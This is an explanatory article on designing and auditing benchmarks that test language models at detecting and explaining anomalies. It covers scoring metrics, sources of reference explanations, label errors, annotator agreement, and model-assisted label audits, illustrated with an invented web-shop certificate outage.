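# Building and judging benchmarks in which language models explain anomalies

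## What a benchmark for explaining anomalies measures

A benchmark for explaining anomalies is a set of test cases for language models. In each case, the model receives data in which something has gone wrong or looks out of place, and it has to identify what is wrong and explain why. The data might be server logs, a sensor series, photographs of factory parts or the states of devices in a smart home. The results matter to people who run such systems, because an engineer who believes a wrong explanation during an outage will repair the wrong thing.

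Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, trace the first formal definitions of an anomaly to the nineteenth century and define one themselves as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, normal behaviour has a probability density p⁺, and a data point x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold so low that normal behaviour rarely falls below it. Outside a few settings, such as certain laws of physics, nobody knows p⁺, so somebody has to decide what normal means for a given machine or shop. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) records the common complaint that general definitions are vague and depend on the field, and attributes this to the variety of forms that anomalies take.

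For most purposes, an anomaly is an observation or event that departs from what is normal for its context. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica. Anomaly reasoning goes beyond detecting an anomaly to explaining what is anomalous, where, of what kind and why.

### An invented outage

Suppose that a web shop takes about 1,000 orders an hour on weekday afternoons. On a Tuesday at 14:00 the hourly figure falls to 600 and stays there. The shop's payment service proves its identity to other programs with a digital certificate. That certificate expired at 14:00, and since then the checkout program has refused to connect. The 600 customers an hour who still get through are paying by invoice. (Shop, customers and certificate are all invented, and the example leaves out most of the mess of a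 real outage.)

An hour with 600 orders is anomalous on a weekday afternoon but would be very good at four in the morning. The low order count is the symptom. The root cause, the earliest fault in the system that produced the symptom, is the expired certificate. An evidence path is a chain of observations that links the two. Here it has three: the order count, the failed calls from checkout to payment in the call trace (a record of which program called which, and whether the call succeeded), and the certificate error in the payment log. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) bases its benchmark of database faults on the same separation of symptom, root cause and evidence path.

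Which cause is "earliest" depends on where the benchmark's builders draw the boundary of the system. Somebody forgot to renew the certificate, perhaps because the reminder went to the inbox of a colleague who had left. If the renewal procedure counts as part of the system, the root cause is the misdirected reminder. Builders have to set this boundary before they write down any correct answers, or two competent engineers will give different ones.

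### Five tasks

A builder can ask a model at least five things about the outage.

| Task | Question | Correct answer for the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is anything wrong? | Yes |
| Locate | When, and in which part of the data? | From 14:00, in the hourly order count |
| Classify | What kind of anomaly is it? | A sudden, lasting drop |
| Explain in words | What happened? | Orders fell by 40% because checkout could no longer connect to the payment service, whose certificate had just expired |
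| Name the root cause | Which fault started it? | The payment service's expired certificate |

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasoning-Centric Time-Series Analysis*, sort such tasks by difficulty into three levels of reasoning. Basic detection is on the lowest level, and root-cause analysis, where a model has to infer causes that the data do not show directly, is on the highest. But a system that can do one task may fail at a related one. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, ran detection programs on a storage system's telemetry, which consisted of 171 measurements taken every minute. Three of the programs that were best at detecting failures did hardly better than chance at identifying the affected measurements. The researchers also asked language models separate questions about whether an anomaly was present, where and when it occurred,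 what type it was and how severe it was. None of the nine earlier time-series benchmarks in their comparison tested verbal explanations.

Terms are used inconsistently in this literature. Stanzione and colleagues use "explainability" for locating the affected measurement and "interpretability" for the account in words, but note that other researchers use the two terms interchangeably. "Classify" can mean identifying either the shape of the anomaly in the data or the kind of fault behind it. Zhou and Yu (2025), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, classify by shape, separating breaks in a trend from changes of frequency and from values outside the normal range. Classifying by kind of fault overlaps with identifying the root cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of failures in cloud services, handles this overlap by scoring the location of the fault, its type, and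 then both together. For example, a model that correctly blames the payment service but wrongly says it is overloaded has the right location and the wrong type.

### The parts of a benchmark and the arithmetic of a score

A case is one outage together with everything needed to test a model on it; other writers call it a "test item" or "task". The input is what the model is given, for instance a week of order counts, the call traces, the logs of a dozen services and an instruction. The reference label is the short answer that counts as correct, here "payment service, expired certificate". The reference explanation is a longer account that a grader compares with the model's free text. The grader may be a few lines of code, a person, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's text. The score summarizes the grades across all cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals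 for AI agents* recommends adding a reference solution to each case, meaning a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the case can be solved and that the graders work.

The builder wants to know about anomaly reasoning as a whole, which is an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers of AI from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls such a concept a measurement construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, for which an evaluator needs a working definition and then proxies, such as sets of problems. The score of an anomaly benchmark is also a proxy. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the components of a construct separately where they can, which is a good reason to keep the five tasks separate.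 An average over all five could rise because a model had become better at noticing outages, even if it had not improved at explaining them.

When the answers are short, the score comes from counting. For example, a model might review 100 hours of the shop's operation, 10 of them anomalous, and flag 12 hours. If 8 of those 12 are anomalous, the model has raised 4 false alarms, missed 2 anomalies and correctly left 86 hours unflagged.

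- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (8 + 86) / 100 = 94%.
- Precision is the share of flagged hours that are anomalous: 8 / 12 = 67%.
- Recall is the share of anomalous hours that the model flagged: 8 / 10 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays near the lower of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

The 94% makes the model look better than it is. A program that called every hour normal would score 90% and find no anomalies. The problem gets worse as anomalies get rarer. Google warns developers that when 1% of cases are positive, a program that always predicts negative scores 99%. A program that flagged all 100 hours would have perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18.

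Kwok and colleagues apply the same precision and recall calculations to evidence. If a model opens the order count, the call trace and two irrelevant logs, it has seen two of the three items on the evidence path, so its recall is 2/3. Two of the four items it opened were relevant, so its precision is 1/2.

### Why a correct label proves less than a correct account

Suppose a benchmark offers four kinds of fault to choose from. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but a language model may do better by using prior knowledge. Expired certificates are a common cause of sudden failures, so a model trained on many outage reports might name one from the order count alone. It would get full marks, but its score wouldn't show whether it can read a log.

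An account contains more claims than a label. It has to state, for instance, that calls from checkout to payment failed, that the failures began at 14:00, and that the payment log contains a certificate error. If a guesser had a one in four chance of getting each claim right, and the claims were independent, it would get all three right about once in 64 attempts. But the claims are far from independent, because a model that has guessed the certificate error can infer the failed calls. The account is therefore stronger evidence than the label, but by less than the factor of 16 that odds of 1 in 64 against 1 in 4 suggest. How much stronger depends on how many details of the reference explanation a model could not have inferred from the answer.

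Researchers have found models giving right answers for bad reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found this to be widespread among image detectors that predate today's language models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), between 50% and 69% of the correct answers of three language models came with flawed reasoning. Those models were small, the questions covered general knowledge and arithmetic, and the researchers set their own cut-off for "flawed", so the rate can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model reading server logs. *MMR-AD* (2026) is closer to the subject but offers less evidence. It shows two larger models correctly calling three images abnormal based on hallucinated details, and it presents those images as a contrast with the researchers' own model. For database diagnosis, Kwok and colleagues use the term "unsupported correct answer"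 for a right diagnosis from a model that did not inspect enough evidence to justify it.

Benchmarks still use labels because they are easy to grade, even if written explanations are better evidence. Suppose the reference explanation is "The payment service's certificate expired at 14:00, so checkout could not connect." One model writes that secure connections to the payment host have failed since two o'clock because its cert lapsed. Another writes that the checkout service's certificate expired at 14:00, so payment could not connect. The second answer is wrong, but it shares nearly all its words with the reference, so a program that counts matching words will rank it above the correct first answer. Someone also has to decide how to score an answer that is true but incomplete, such as "payment is down", and one that gets the certificate right but adds a database failure that never happened.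 These decisions need to be written down in a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an explanation.

Anthropic describes grading code as brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Judge models handle variation better, but they do not always give the same answer the same grade, and they are language models themselves, like the systems they grade. The score also depends on choices that readers rarely see, such as the cut-off for a valid explanation. *SmartBench* (2026), a test on smart-home data, used a judge model to score explanations against human-written ones and counted a score of 4 or better as valid. Most models reached that score on fewer than 70% of the anomalies. A cut-off of 3 would have given the same explanations an equal or higher pass rate.

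### True, convincing, faithful

An explanation can be judged on three separate properties. It is true if it matches the data, for example if the certificate did expire and the calls did fail. It is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

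The explanation "Checkout lost its connection because the payment certificate expired at 14:00, as the payment log confirms" can be true and convince most engineers, but it is unfaithful if the model never opened the payment log and picked the certificate because such failures are common. "A rival shop started a sale at 14:00" might be false and still convince a marketing manager, yet accurately report how the model reached its answer. A model that wrote "I chose the certificate because it came first in the list of options" could be faithful and persuade nobody.

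Which property matters depends on who will use the explanation. An engineer in the middle of the outage mainly needs the truth about the payment service. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model next month needs faithfulness more, because a true explanation that the model reached by luck is no reason to expect a true one in the next case. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that, for an older kind of explanation that assigns each input a share in a prediction, whether to be true to the model or to the data depends on the application.

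Comparison with a reference explanation mainly tests truth. Having a reference is an advantage of the anomaly setting, because free-text explanations often have no correct version to compare them with, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes for language models in general. Plausibility also affects the result when the person or model doing the comparing finds fluent text easier to believe. The comparison doesn't measure faithfulness, because the reference explanation describes the shop, not the model. Researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary between tasks and models.

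### Questions for builders and reviewers

Whoever builds such a benchmark, or has to judge one that others built, meets the following questions in roughly this order.

1. Where do the anomalies come from, and how does anyone know their causes? Builders can collect real outages, or use fault injection, which means breaking a working system on purpose so that they know what they broke.
2. Are the reference labels right, and can a competent person solve each case from the input alone? If the payment log is missing from the input, nobody can find the certificate error in it.
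3. Could a model score well through a shortcut, a feature of the test that yields correct answers without the reasoning it is meant to measure?
4. Were the cases, or text about them, in the model's training data (contamination)?
5. Who or what grades the written explanations, and by which rubric?
6. How often does the grader err, in which direction, and does the published score allow for it?
7. When the model names the right cause, had it looked at the evidence?
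8. What would a high score still leave unknown, about faithfulness in particular?
9. Given the answers to all of these, what may a reader conclude about the model?

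## Obtaining anomalies and reference explanations

The cause of the web shop's outage is certain because the shop is fictional. A builder who collects order counts from a real shop cannot be certain what caused an outage, but if the builder invents the counts, real outages may look different. Builders deal with this in four main ways: they plant anomalies in artificial data, break a working system on purpose, ask people to explain real cases, or ask language models to explain real data.

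### Planting anomalies in artificial data

A program can generate a normal series and then alter it. For the web shop, it might generate a plausible week of order counts, multiply every count after 14:00 on Tuesday by 0.6, and save both versions. The anomaly is the difference between the two versions, so nobody has to search for it.

Lan, Le and colleagues (2025), in *AXIS*, built their Semantic Anomaly Benchmark with a program that adds anomalies to clean series. The anomalies come from a fixed vocabulary that includes sudden spikes, shifts in level and breaks in a repeating pattern. The program also supplies a label and a short description of each anomaly. A language model then writes a multiple-choice, true-or-false or open-ended question about a stretch of the series. A more powerful model answers the question in at most 150 words, using a summary of the whole series, the description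 of the anomaly, and the values in the stretch, each next to the value it would have had without the anomaly. This answer becomes the reference explanation after a check that it agrees with the label.

The anomaly is therefore certain, but the explanation can be wrong because a model wrote it. In one published example, the program planted five spikes. The reference explanation lists five elevated values that stand out from a baseline of about 0.7: 2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05 and 0.71. The fifth is at the baseline. Perhaps the model listed five because it had read that number in the description. The true-or-false answer is still correct, but a strict grader could mark down a model that counted four.

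Lan and colleagues also had human experts rate the tested models' answers to 140 questions, with two experts for each question. The questionnaire showed them each reference as the "expected answer", so their ratings are weak evidence that the references are right.

Once the program that generates artificial data works, each new case takes little more than two calls to a language model. But the program can't supply a root cause. If it lowers an order count by 40%, no real event, such as an expired certificate, caused the drop. The reference explanation can still explain why a stretch of data is abnormal compared with the rest of the series. That is enough to test whether a model can detect, locate, classify and describe an anomaly, but the builder would have to invent any root cause.

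### Breaking a system on purpose

Fault injection supplies the missing cause. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, used three simulated mechanical systems, which are easier to control than software. In the simplest, a ball falls and bounces for ten seconds. Its path y depends on its starting state x₀ and on a list of parameters θ, namely gravity, air drag, mass and the coefficient of restitution (the share of its speed that the ball keeps in a bounce):

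y = Sim(θ, x₀)

Partway through the simulation, the program replaces one of the parameters, and the simulation continues with the new value. The program then adds measurement noise. The language model receives the noisy position, velocity and ground contact, and has to name the parameter that changed or answer that none did. Because the program sets the parameters, nobody has to look at the data to know the correct answer.

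Even so, some of these cases have no solution. A change in the coefficient of restitution has no effect after the ball's last bounce. If the change comes before the first bounce, the path is the same as if the new value had applied from the start, so the data don't show that a change occurred. Once the ball lies still, a change in gravity can look like a change in mass, because the contact signal depends only on their product.

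To filter out such cases, Bendinelli and colleagues run the simulation two more times, once without the change and once with the new value from the start. They compare the original path with each of these, and for every measured channel they compute

R = Δ / σ

where Δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two paths and σ is the noise to expect in that channel. They keep a case only if both comparisons give an R above 2 in at least one channel, at the higher of their two noise levels. This removes changes that leave no trace and changes that might have been there all along. Confusions between two parameters need hand-written rules for each system, and the researchers call the whole procedure a heuristic. A full check would have to search through every other starting state, parameter and moment that might produce the same path.

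The best agent they tested, which ran on GPT-5.5, named the right answer in 93% of cases with low noise and 83% with four times as much noise. Guessing would have scored 19%. When the researchers withheld the description of the system and the names of the channels and answers, accuracy at the higher noise level fell from 83% to 51%. A builder who gives a model the shop's logs without explaining what each service does may see a similar drop and could mistake it for poor reasoning.

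An injected fault comes with a reference label but without a reference explanation. A good explanation of a rise in gravity would mention that the ball's velocity changes more steeply between bounces and that the bounces come closer together. The simulator computes all of this, but the answer key contains only the name of the parameter. The label leaves even more unexplained in software. An engineer who sets the shop's certificate to expire at 14:00 doesn't yet know whether the payment log recorded an error, or whether orders fell because payments failed or because checkout kept retrying and slowed down the whole site. Somebody has to work out the evidence path afterwards. Kwok and colleagues label such paths in DataTrace, while TraceBench and an earlier benchmark of computer and water systems label only the fault.

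*LEMMA-RCA* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, first released in 2024. It covers two cloud platforms made of microservices (small programs that together provide one service) and two test plants for water treatment and distribution. In one case, the researchers filled a database's disk. The database could no longer save new data, and errors spread to the services that depended on it, including the ratings service. This is a decent account of how the fault spread, but it appears only in the paper's appendix. The labels give only the time of the fault and the component where it began.

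Zheng and colleagues claim to provide "real system faults" and criticise earlier datasets for using manually injected ones. But their appendix describes controlled scenarios in which they raised the processor load on one component to imitate a bug, pushed a faulty configuration, and increased the number of requests over about 48 hours until two components ran out of memory. The water data come from deliberate attacks on the test plants. The data are more realistic than a simulation because actual machines failed. However, the researchers chose the faults, so the dataset doesn't show how often outages come from full disks or expired certificates.

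Running real machines is also slow. Each fault on the larger cloud platform took at least 49 hours, and the data from four faults filled 765 gigabytes. With only four faults, each one changes a score by 25 percentage points. The best of six diagnosis programs, none of them a language model, put the right component first for three of the four faults, a score of 75%.

Preparing the recordings can also cause problems. For the water plants, the researchers made two-hour pieces with one attack in the middle of each, and where attacks were too close together, they spliced in normal data from before and after. If a benchmark asked when the attack happened, a model could do well by always answering "after about an hour". Several experts reviewed the fault labels, but Zheng and colleagues do not quantify how much the experts agreed.

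### Asking people to explain real cases

For a real outage, the reference explanation could come from the report the shop's engineers wrote afterwards. They could inspect every machine, and orders recovered when they renewed the certificate, which is strong evidence that the certificate was the cause. For many real anomalies, nobody has that kind of access or evidence.

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs and screenshots of odd situations collected from four Reddit forums. In three tasks, models write a description of what is odd, an explanation of why it is odd, and a justification of how it might have come about. One example in the instructions to annotators is a bowl of soup served with a fork and no spoon. The description is that the spoon is missing, and the explanation is that people eat soup with a spoon. A justification might be that the waiter laid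 the table before anyone had ordered.

Only the justification concerns a cause, and the annotators had to guess it because they had no way to find out what had really happened. Their instructions asked only for something realistic and plausible in at most two sentences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues accept that several justifications can be right, so they had three people compare GPT-4o's justifications with the human ones for plausibility, relevance and creativity. The raters seldom preferred GPT-4o's. But the human justifications were sometimes imaginative at the expense of plausibility, so in a few cases the reference was less believable than GPT-4o's justification.

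Human explanations take a lot of labour. The researchers downloaded 4,000 posts, an automatic filter left 1,725 images, and the final set has 361 images containing 334 anomalies. Five crowd workers, paid $10 an hour, wrote down what was wrong with each image. Experts then merged the five accounts into one and added the justification. If a worker needed three minutes per image, the first round cost about $900 for the final 361 images alone, not counting the experts' time.

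Three annotators also rated how severe, how surprising and how hard to notice each anomaly was. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.62 for severity, 0.32 for surprise and 0.23 for difficulty. The difficulty score is low partly because most of the anomalies were easy to notice, and a measure that copes better with such lopsided ratings gave 0.76. These figures don't cover the explanations, because the experts had merged the workers' accounts into a single text and there was no second version to compare.

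The merged list may also be incomplete. If a model spots a real anomaly that all the annotators missed, it is scored as a false alarm. What counts as odd also depends on where people live. The researchers found four anomalies that seemed odd only by Western norms, and GPT-4o flagged all four.

The benefit of using real anomalies is realism. Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task on their own photographs and on WHOOPS, an older set of odd images made with image generators. Its F1 was 51% on the photographs and 85% on WHOOPS, partly because the generated scenes are less cluttered. Artificial images can also contain giveaways. In another set, made by inserting objects into real photographs, the editing sometimes left half an elephant in the picture, which a model can flag without any common sense. A drop in order counts may be just as conspicuous if a program created it by multiplying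 them by 0.6.

### Asking models to explain real data

Few builders can pay people to explain tens of thousands of cases. In *Time-RA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain the nearly 40,000 cases in their dataset, RATs40K, which they built in four steps.

1. They took public datasets of heart recordings, server measurements, road traffic and other series in which anomalies were already marked. They cut these into segments of 16 to 128 time steps. About 84% of the segments are anomalous.
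2. They gave every segment to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt included the field that the data came from and whether the segment was anomalous. Each model wrote an explanation and chose a type of anomaly, from 14 types for single series or 6 for several series together. This produced 158,340 answers, four for each segment.
3. GPT-4 scored the four answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them, and the researchers kept the top one.
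4. GPT-4 criticised the winning answer and rewrote it where it saw room for improvement. The result is the reference explanation.

None of these models had access to the cause of the anomaly. Yang and colleagues print one explanation for three out-of-step heart-monitor channels. It ends with a list of possible causes, "sensor misalignment, physiological irregularities, or external interference", that is broad enough to cover nearly any problem with a heart monitor.

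The prompts could also mislead the models. If someone had mislabeled a normal segment as anomalous, all four models would have received the label as fact and explained an anomaly that wasn't there. The dataset's inventory lists 900 segments of a mathematically generated series under "IoT", meaning internet-connected devices. A model that accepts this label may well write about a faulty sensor, even though no sensor produced the data.

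The choice between the four answers wasn't blind either. GPT-4's input named the model that had written each answer, and the sample ranking in its instructions put GPT-4o, from the same company, first. That doesn't prove that GPT-4 favoured GPT-4o, but hiding the names would have been easy.

Seven experts checked the labels on a subset of the data. Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as strong on whether a segment was anomalous and slightly lower on the type of anomaly, but give the figures only in a chart. Strong agreement on whether a segment was anomalous is unsurprising, because the models had received that answer in the prompt. The comparison of types was lenient, since experts could rank several plausible types and a match with any of their top choices counted as correct. People also rated the explanations for 150 samples, fewer than one in 250. The average scores for clarity,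 factual soundness, usefulness and two other qualities lay between 4.04 and 4.58 out of 5. These scores suggest that the explanations read well and fit the visible data, but the raters could not have known whether an explanation gave the true cause, such as a slipped sensor on a patient's chest.

When models write the references, a high score may mean only that two models agree, and a model that is better than its annotators will lose points wherever it corrects them. Suppose four models are given the shop's order count but no logs, and are told that Tuesday afternoon is anomalous. Three of them blame an overloaded server because that is a common problem, and GPT-4 picks the best written of the three answers, so "server overload" becomes the reference. A new model that makes the same guess then gets full marks, while one that correctly identifies the certificate as the cause gets none.

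The seriousness of this circularity depends on what outside information the annotating models were given. In RATs40K, the labels "anomalous" and "normal" come from the original datasets, so detection scores are not circular. (They have another weakness, which is that a program that labelled every segment anomalous would have an F1 of about 0.91, while the best language model in the tests on single series scored 0.90.) The annotating models did, however, produce the types and explanations themselves. The model that wrote the references for Lan and colleagues was at least given what the program had planted, so its explanations are tied to a fact that doesn't depend on any model's output.

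Grading can add to the circularity. Yang and colleagues measure how similar a tested model's text is to the reference. They also score the logic of the explanations with GPT-4, which had chosen and corrected the references. They report results only for smaller open models that had not served as annotators, so it is unclear how much a model would gain from having written some of the references itself.

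### Which way suits which claim

The table separates simulated systems from running ones, because the same method of fault injection gives quite different data in the two settings.

| Source of cases | Realism | Certainty of cause | Scale | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted anomalies (Lan and colleagues) | Low | The alteration is certain, but it has no cause in the world | Almost unlimited | The model recognises and describes unusual patterns |
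| Faults in a simulation (Bendinelli and colleagues) | Low | Certain | Thousands of cases | The model can infer a cause from data and a description of the system |
| Faults in a running system (Zheng and colleagues) | Fairly high, but researchers choose the faults | High, unless something else failed at the same time | A few dozen faults | The model finds the faulty component in a system like this one |
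| Real cases explained by people (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | High | From strong, after a successful repair, to a guess, for a photograph | Hundreds of cases | The model notices and makes sense of what people find odd |
| Real data explained by models (Yang and colleagues) | High for the data, unknown for the explanations | Low | Tens of thousands of cases | The model explains anomalies much as the annotating models do |

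To show that a model can find root causes, researchers need cases with known causes, which in practice means injected faults or well-documented repairs. They also need to test the model on a system that resembles the one in their claim. Bendinelli and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of readiness for complex industrial use, and a bouncing ball is very different from a payment service. Explanations written by models are more useful for training than for testing, but they can show whether a small, cheap model has learned to imitate a large one, because the builder then wants to measure agreement with the large model.

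A builder can combine these methods. For the web shop, an engineer could let the certificate expire on a test copy of the site and save the logs. A language model that is told about the expired certificate could draft the explanation, and the engineer could check each step against the logs. This takes much less time than writing the explanation from scratch, and the cause is known without relying on the model. The builder could then use a few dozen real outages, with reports from the engineers who repaired them, to test whether models that do well on the test copy also do well on unplanned failures.

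## Checking that labels are right and cases can be solved

Suppose an engineer lets the certificate expire on a test copy of the shop, saves the logs and enters "payment service, expired certificate" in the answer key. The case can still have any of three defects.

The label may be wrong. Perhaps the order database ran out of disk space at 13:50 and nobody noticed, so payments had already stopped when the certificate expired. The case may also be ambiguous, with several defensible answers. If a new version of the checkout program went live at 14:00 too, one competent engineer will blame the release and another will blame the certificate. Or the input may lack the evidence. If somebody exported the order counts and the call trace but forgot the payment log, the label is correct but a model can only guess it.

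A builder can correct a wrong label. If a case is ambiguous, the builder has to narrow the question or accept more answers, and has to remove the case if neither works. If a case lacks the evidence needed to solve it, the builder has to add the missing log or change the correct answer to "the cause cannot be determined".

School arithmetic tests have such defects too, but anyone who doubts an answer can redo the sum. Anomaly labels are harder to check. Whether 600 orders an hour is abnormal depends on context that an annotator may not have, such as whether that Tuesday was a public holiday. The boundaries of an anomaly are also vague. The outage might end when the engineers renew the certificate, or an hour later when customers have come back. And people often infer causes after the event. If the engineers renewed the certificate and restarted checkout within the same five minutes, they can't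 tell from the recovery which step helped, and in the incident report they will name the one they believe did.

Even labels that only mark where a series is anomalous can be unreliable. Park and Kang note in *PaAno* (2026) that in several popular datasets, some points marked as anomalies look just like normal ones. Other datasets rest on the assumption that an anomaly occurs only once in a series, or only at its end. Liu and Paparrizos corrected inconsistent labels when they built TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark for anomaly detectors. Under stricter evaluation of this kind, large neural networks had no significant advantage over simpler programs. The labels explain only part of this result, because the stricter protocols also changed how detectors are scored.

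### What wrong labels do to a score

Let a be a model's true accuracy and e the share of cases with a wrong label. Let q be the probability that, on a case with a wrong label, a wrong answer from the model happens to match it. The model earns a point if it is right and the label is right, or if it is wrong in the same way as the label:

observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

For a = 0.95, e = 0.10 and q = 0.2, this is 0.855 + 0.001 = 0.856. A model that is right 95% of the time would score about 86%, and a perfect model would score 90%. Differences between models also shrink. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81.2%, so a 5-point gap becomes 4.4 points.

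A reader who knows e and q can solve the equation for a, but usually nobody knows them well enough. For example, if the observed score is 85.6%, q is 0.2 and e is somewhere between 5% and 14%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to more than 99%.

The formula also assumes that the model is as accurate on cases with wrong labels as on cases with right ones. When it isn't, wrong labels can reverse a ranking. If 10 of 100 cases have wrong labels, a model that answers all 100 correctly scores 90%. A model that gives the wrong label on those 10 and answers the rest correctly scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

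That could happen if the model had learned the labels in training, or if it makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote them. Shared mistakes are a particular risk with model-written labels like those in RATs40K. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a milder case among reward models, which score other models' answers. On tasks that ask which of several answers is best, one reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that their audit had flagged as probably wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they could not check because they had no access to the training data.

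### Two annotators and Cohen's kappa

The traditional check is double annotation, in which two people judge every case without seeing each other's answers. For example, two engineers might separately decide whether each of 100 cases can be solved from its input.

| | Second engineer: solvable | Second engineer: not solvable |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: solvable | 80 | 8 |
| First engineer: not solvable | 6 | 6 |

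They agree on 86 cases. But both call most cases solvable, so they would often agree even if they answered at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first engineer calls 88% of cases solvable and the second 86%, so pₑ = 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.14 = 0.774. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), about 0.38, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. This low value reflects a real problem, since at least one engineer doubted 20 of the cases but both doubted only 6.

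A builder should publish the counts together with kappa, because kappa, like alpha, can be low when most judgments fall in one category. A third person then decides the 14 disputed cases, preferably after reading both engineers' reasons. Two annotators can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance because they were trained on the same troubleshooting manual.

### Letting models choose what people check

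Double annotation gets expensive with thousands of cases, so several teams have used disagreement among models to choose which cases people should check first. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several frontier models samples of questions from fifteen older benchmarks of mathematics, logic, reading and other skills, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels, removed badly posed questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

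In the fourteen benchmarks without images, the revision removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly posed and corrected only 26 labels. If anomaly benchmarks are similar, a builder who checks only whether labels are right will miss most of the faulty questions. On 300 school mathematics problems from the SVAMP benchmark, the revision cut models' average number of apparent errors from 18.8 to 4.3.

However, nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every benchmark after the clean-up, so some of the errors were real. Developers tend to retire a benchmark when scores reach about 95% and to blame the remaining errors on bad labels.

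Vendrow and colleagues describe their count of bad questions as a lower bound, because nobody inspects a question when every model agrees with its wrong label. Human checkers also introduce errors. When the team compared 100 of its mathematics questions with an earlier re-annotation by experts, the two matched on 99. On the remaining question, an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

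Inspecting every question that any model gets wrong produces a long queue if some of the models are weak. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, takes the ability of each respondent into account. Land and Bikel applied it to the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They modelled the probability that an answer matches the label as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(k(θ − b))

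where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, k is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d.

If an item's label is right, d should be close to 1, but stronger models match a wrong label less often than weaker models do. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit the answers better. After setting aside items with tied or unanimous answers, they flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

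Reviewing some 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 gave those verdicts after reading arguments from models on both sides. When the researchers reviewed the top flagged items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label where "subjective" would have been a better verdict. Strong models may also share a bias, and GPT-5.4 would then confirm flags that they had raised for a bad reason. The method also missed roughly four in ten of the items that GPT-5.4 considered bad, since about 700 of them were flagged and about 550, or 3% of the unflagged items, were not.

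Difficult cases can be flagged even when their labels are right. Six flagged items came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that two independent experts had to answer correctly before the builders accepted them. Land and Bikel assumed that those labels were right. Weaker models appeared to guess on these items, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. An outage case would produce the same pattern if every strong model wrongly named the new checkout release as the cause and only one line in the payment log ruled it out. Deleting all flagged cases would therefore remove some of the best ones.

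The method also needs many models. Of the 100 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 98% were mislabelled when Land and Bikel used all 114 models, but only 71% when they used seven. Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject a label was nearly as accurate, at 91.5% for the top 200 items compared with 95% for the full method.

Model disagreement was a much less reliable sign of label errors in an audit of cybersecurity tests. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the label. An automated verifier with web search checked 998 of them, confirming label errors in 238 (23.8%) and judging 653 to be false alarms. The two audits differ in their flagging rule, subject, panel of models and verifier, so the gap between 81% and 23.8% has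 many possible explanations. One may be that security questions depend on catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack techniques that keep changing, so most of the models could easily share an outdated fact.

Berriche and colleagues warn against reading 23.8% as the benchmarks' error rate, since they checked only questions that already looked suspicious. Dividing 238 by all 48,662 questions gives 0.5%, but that isn't a reliable estimate either, because it counts every unflagged label as correct.

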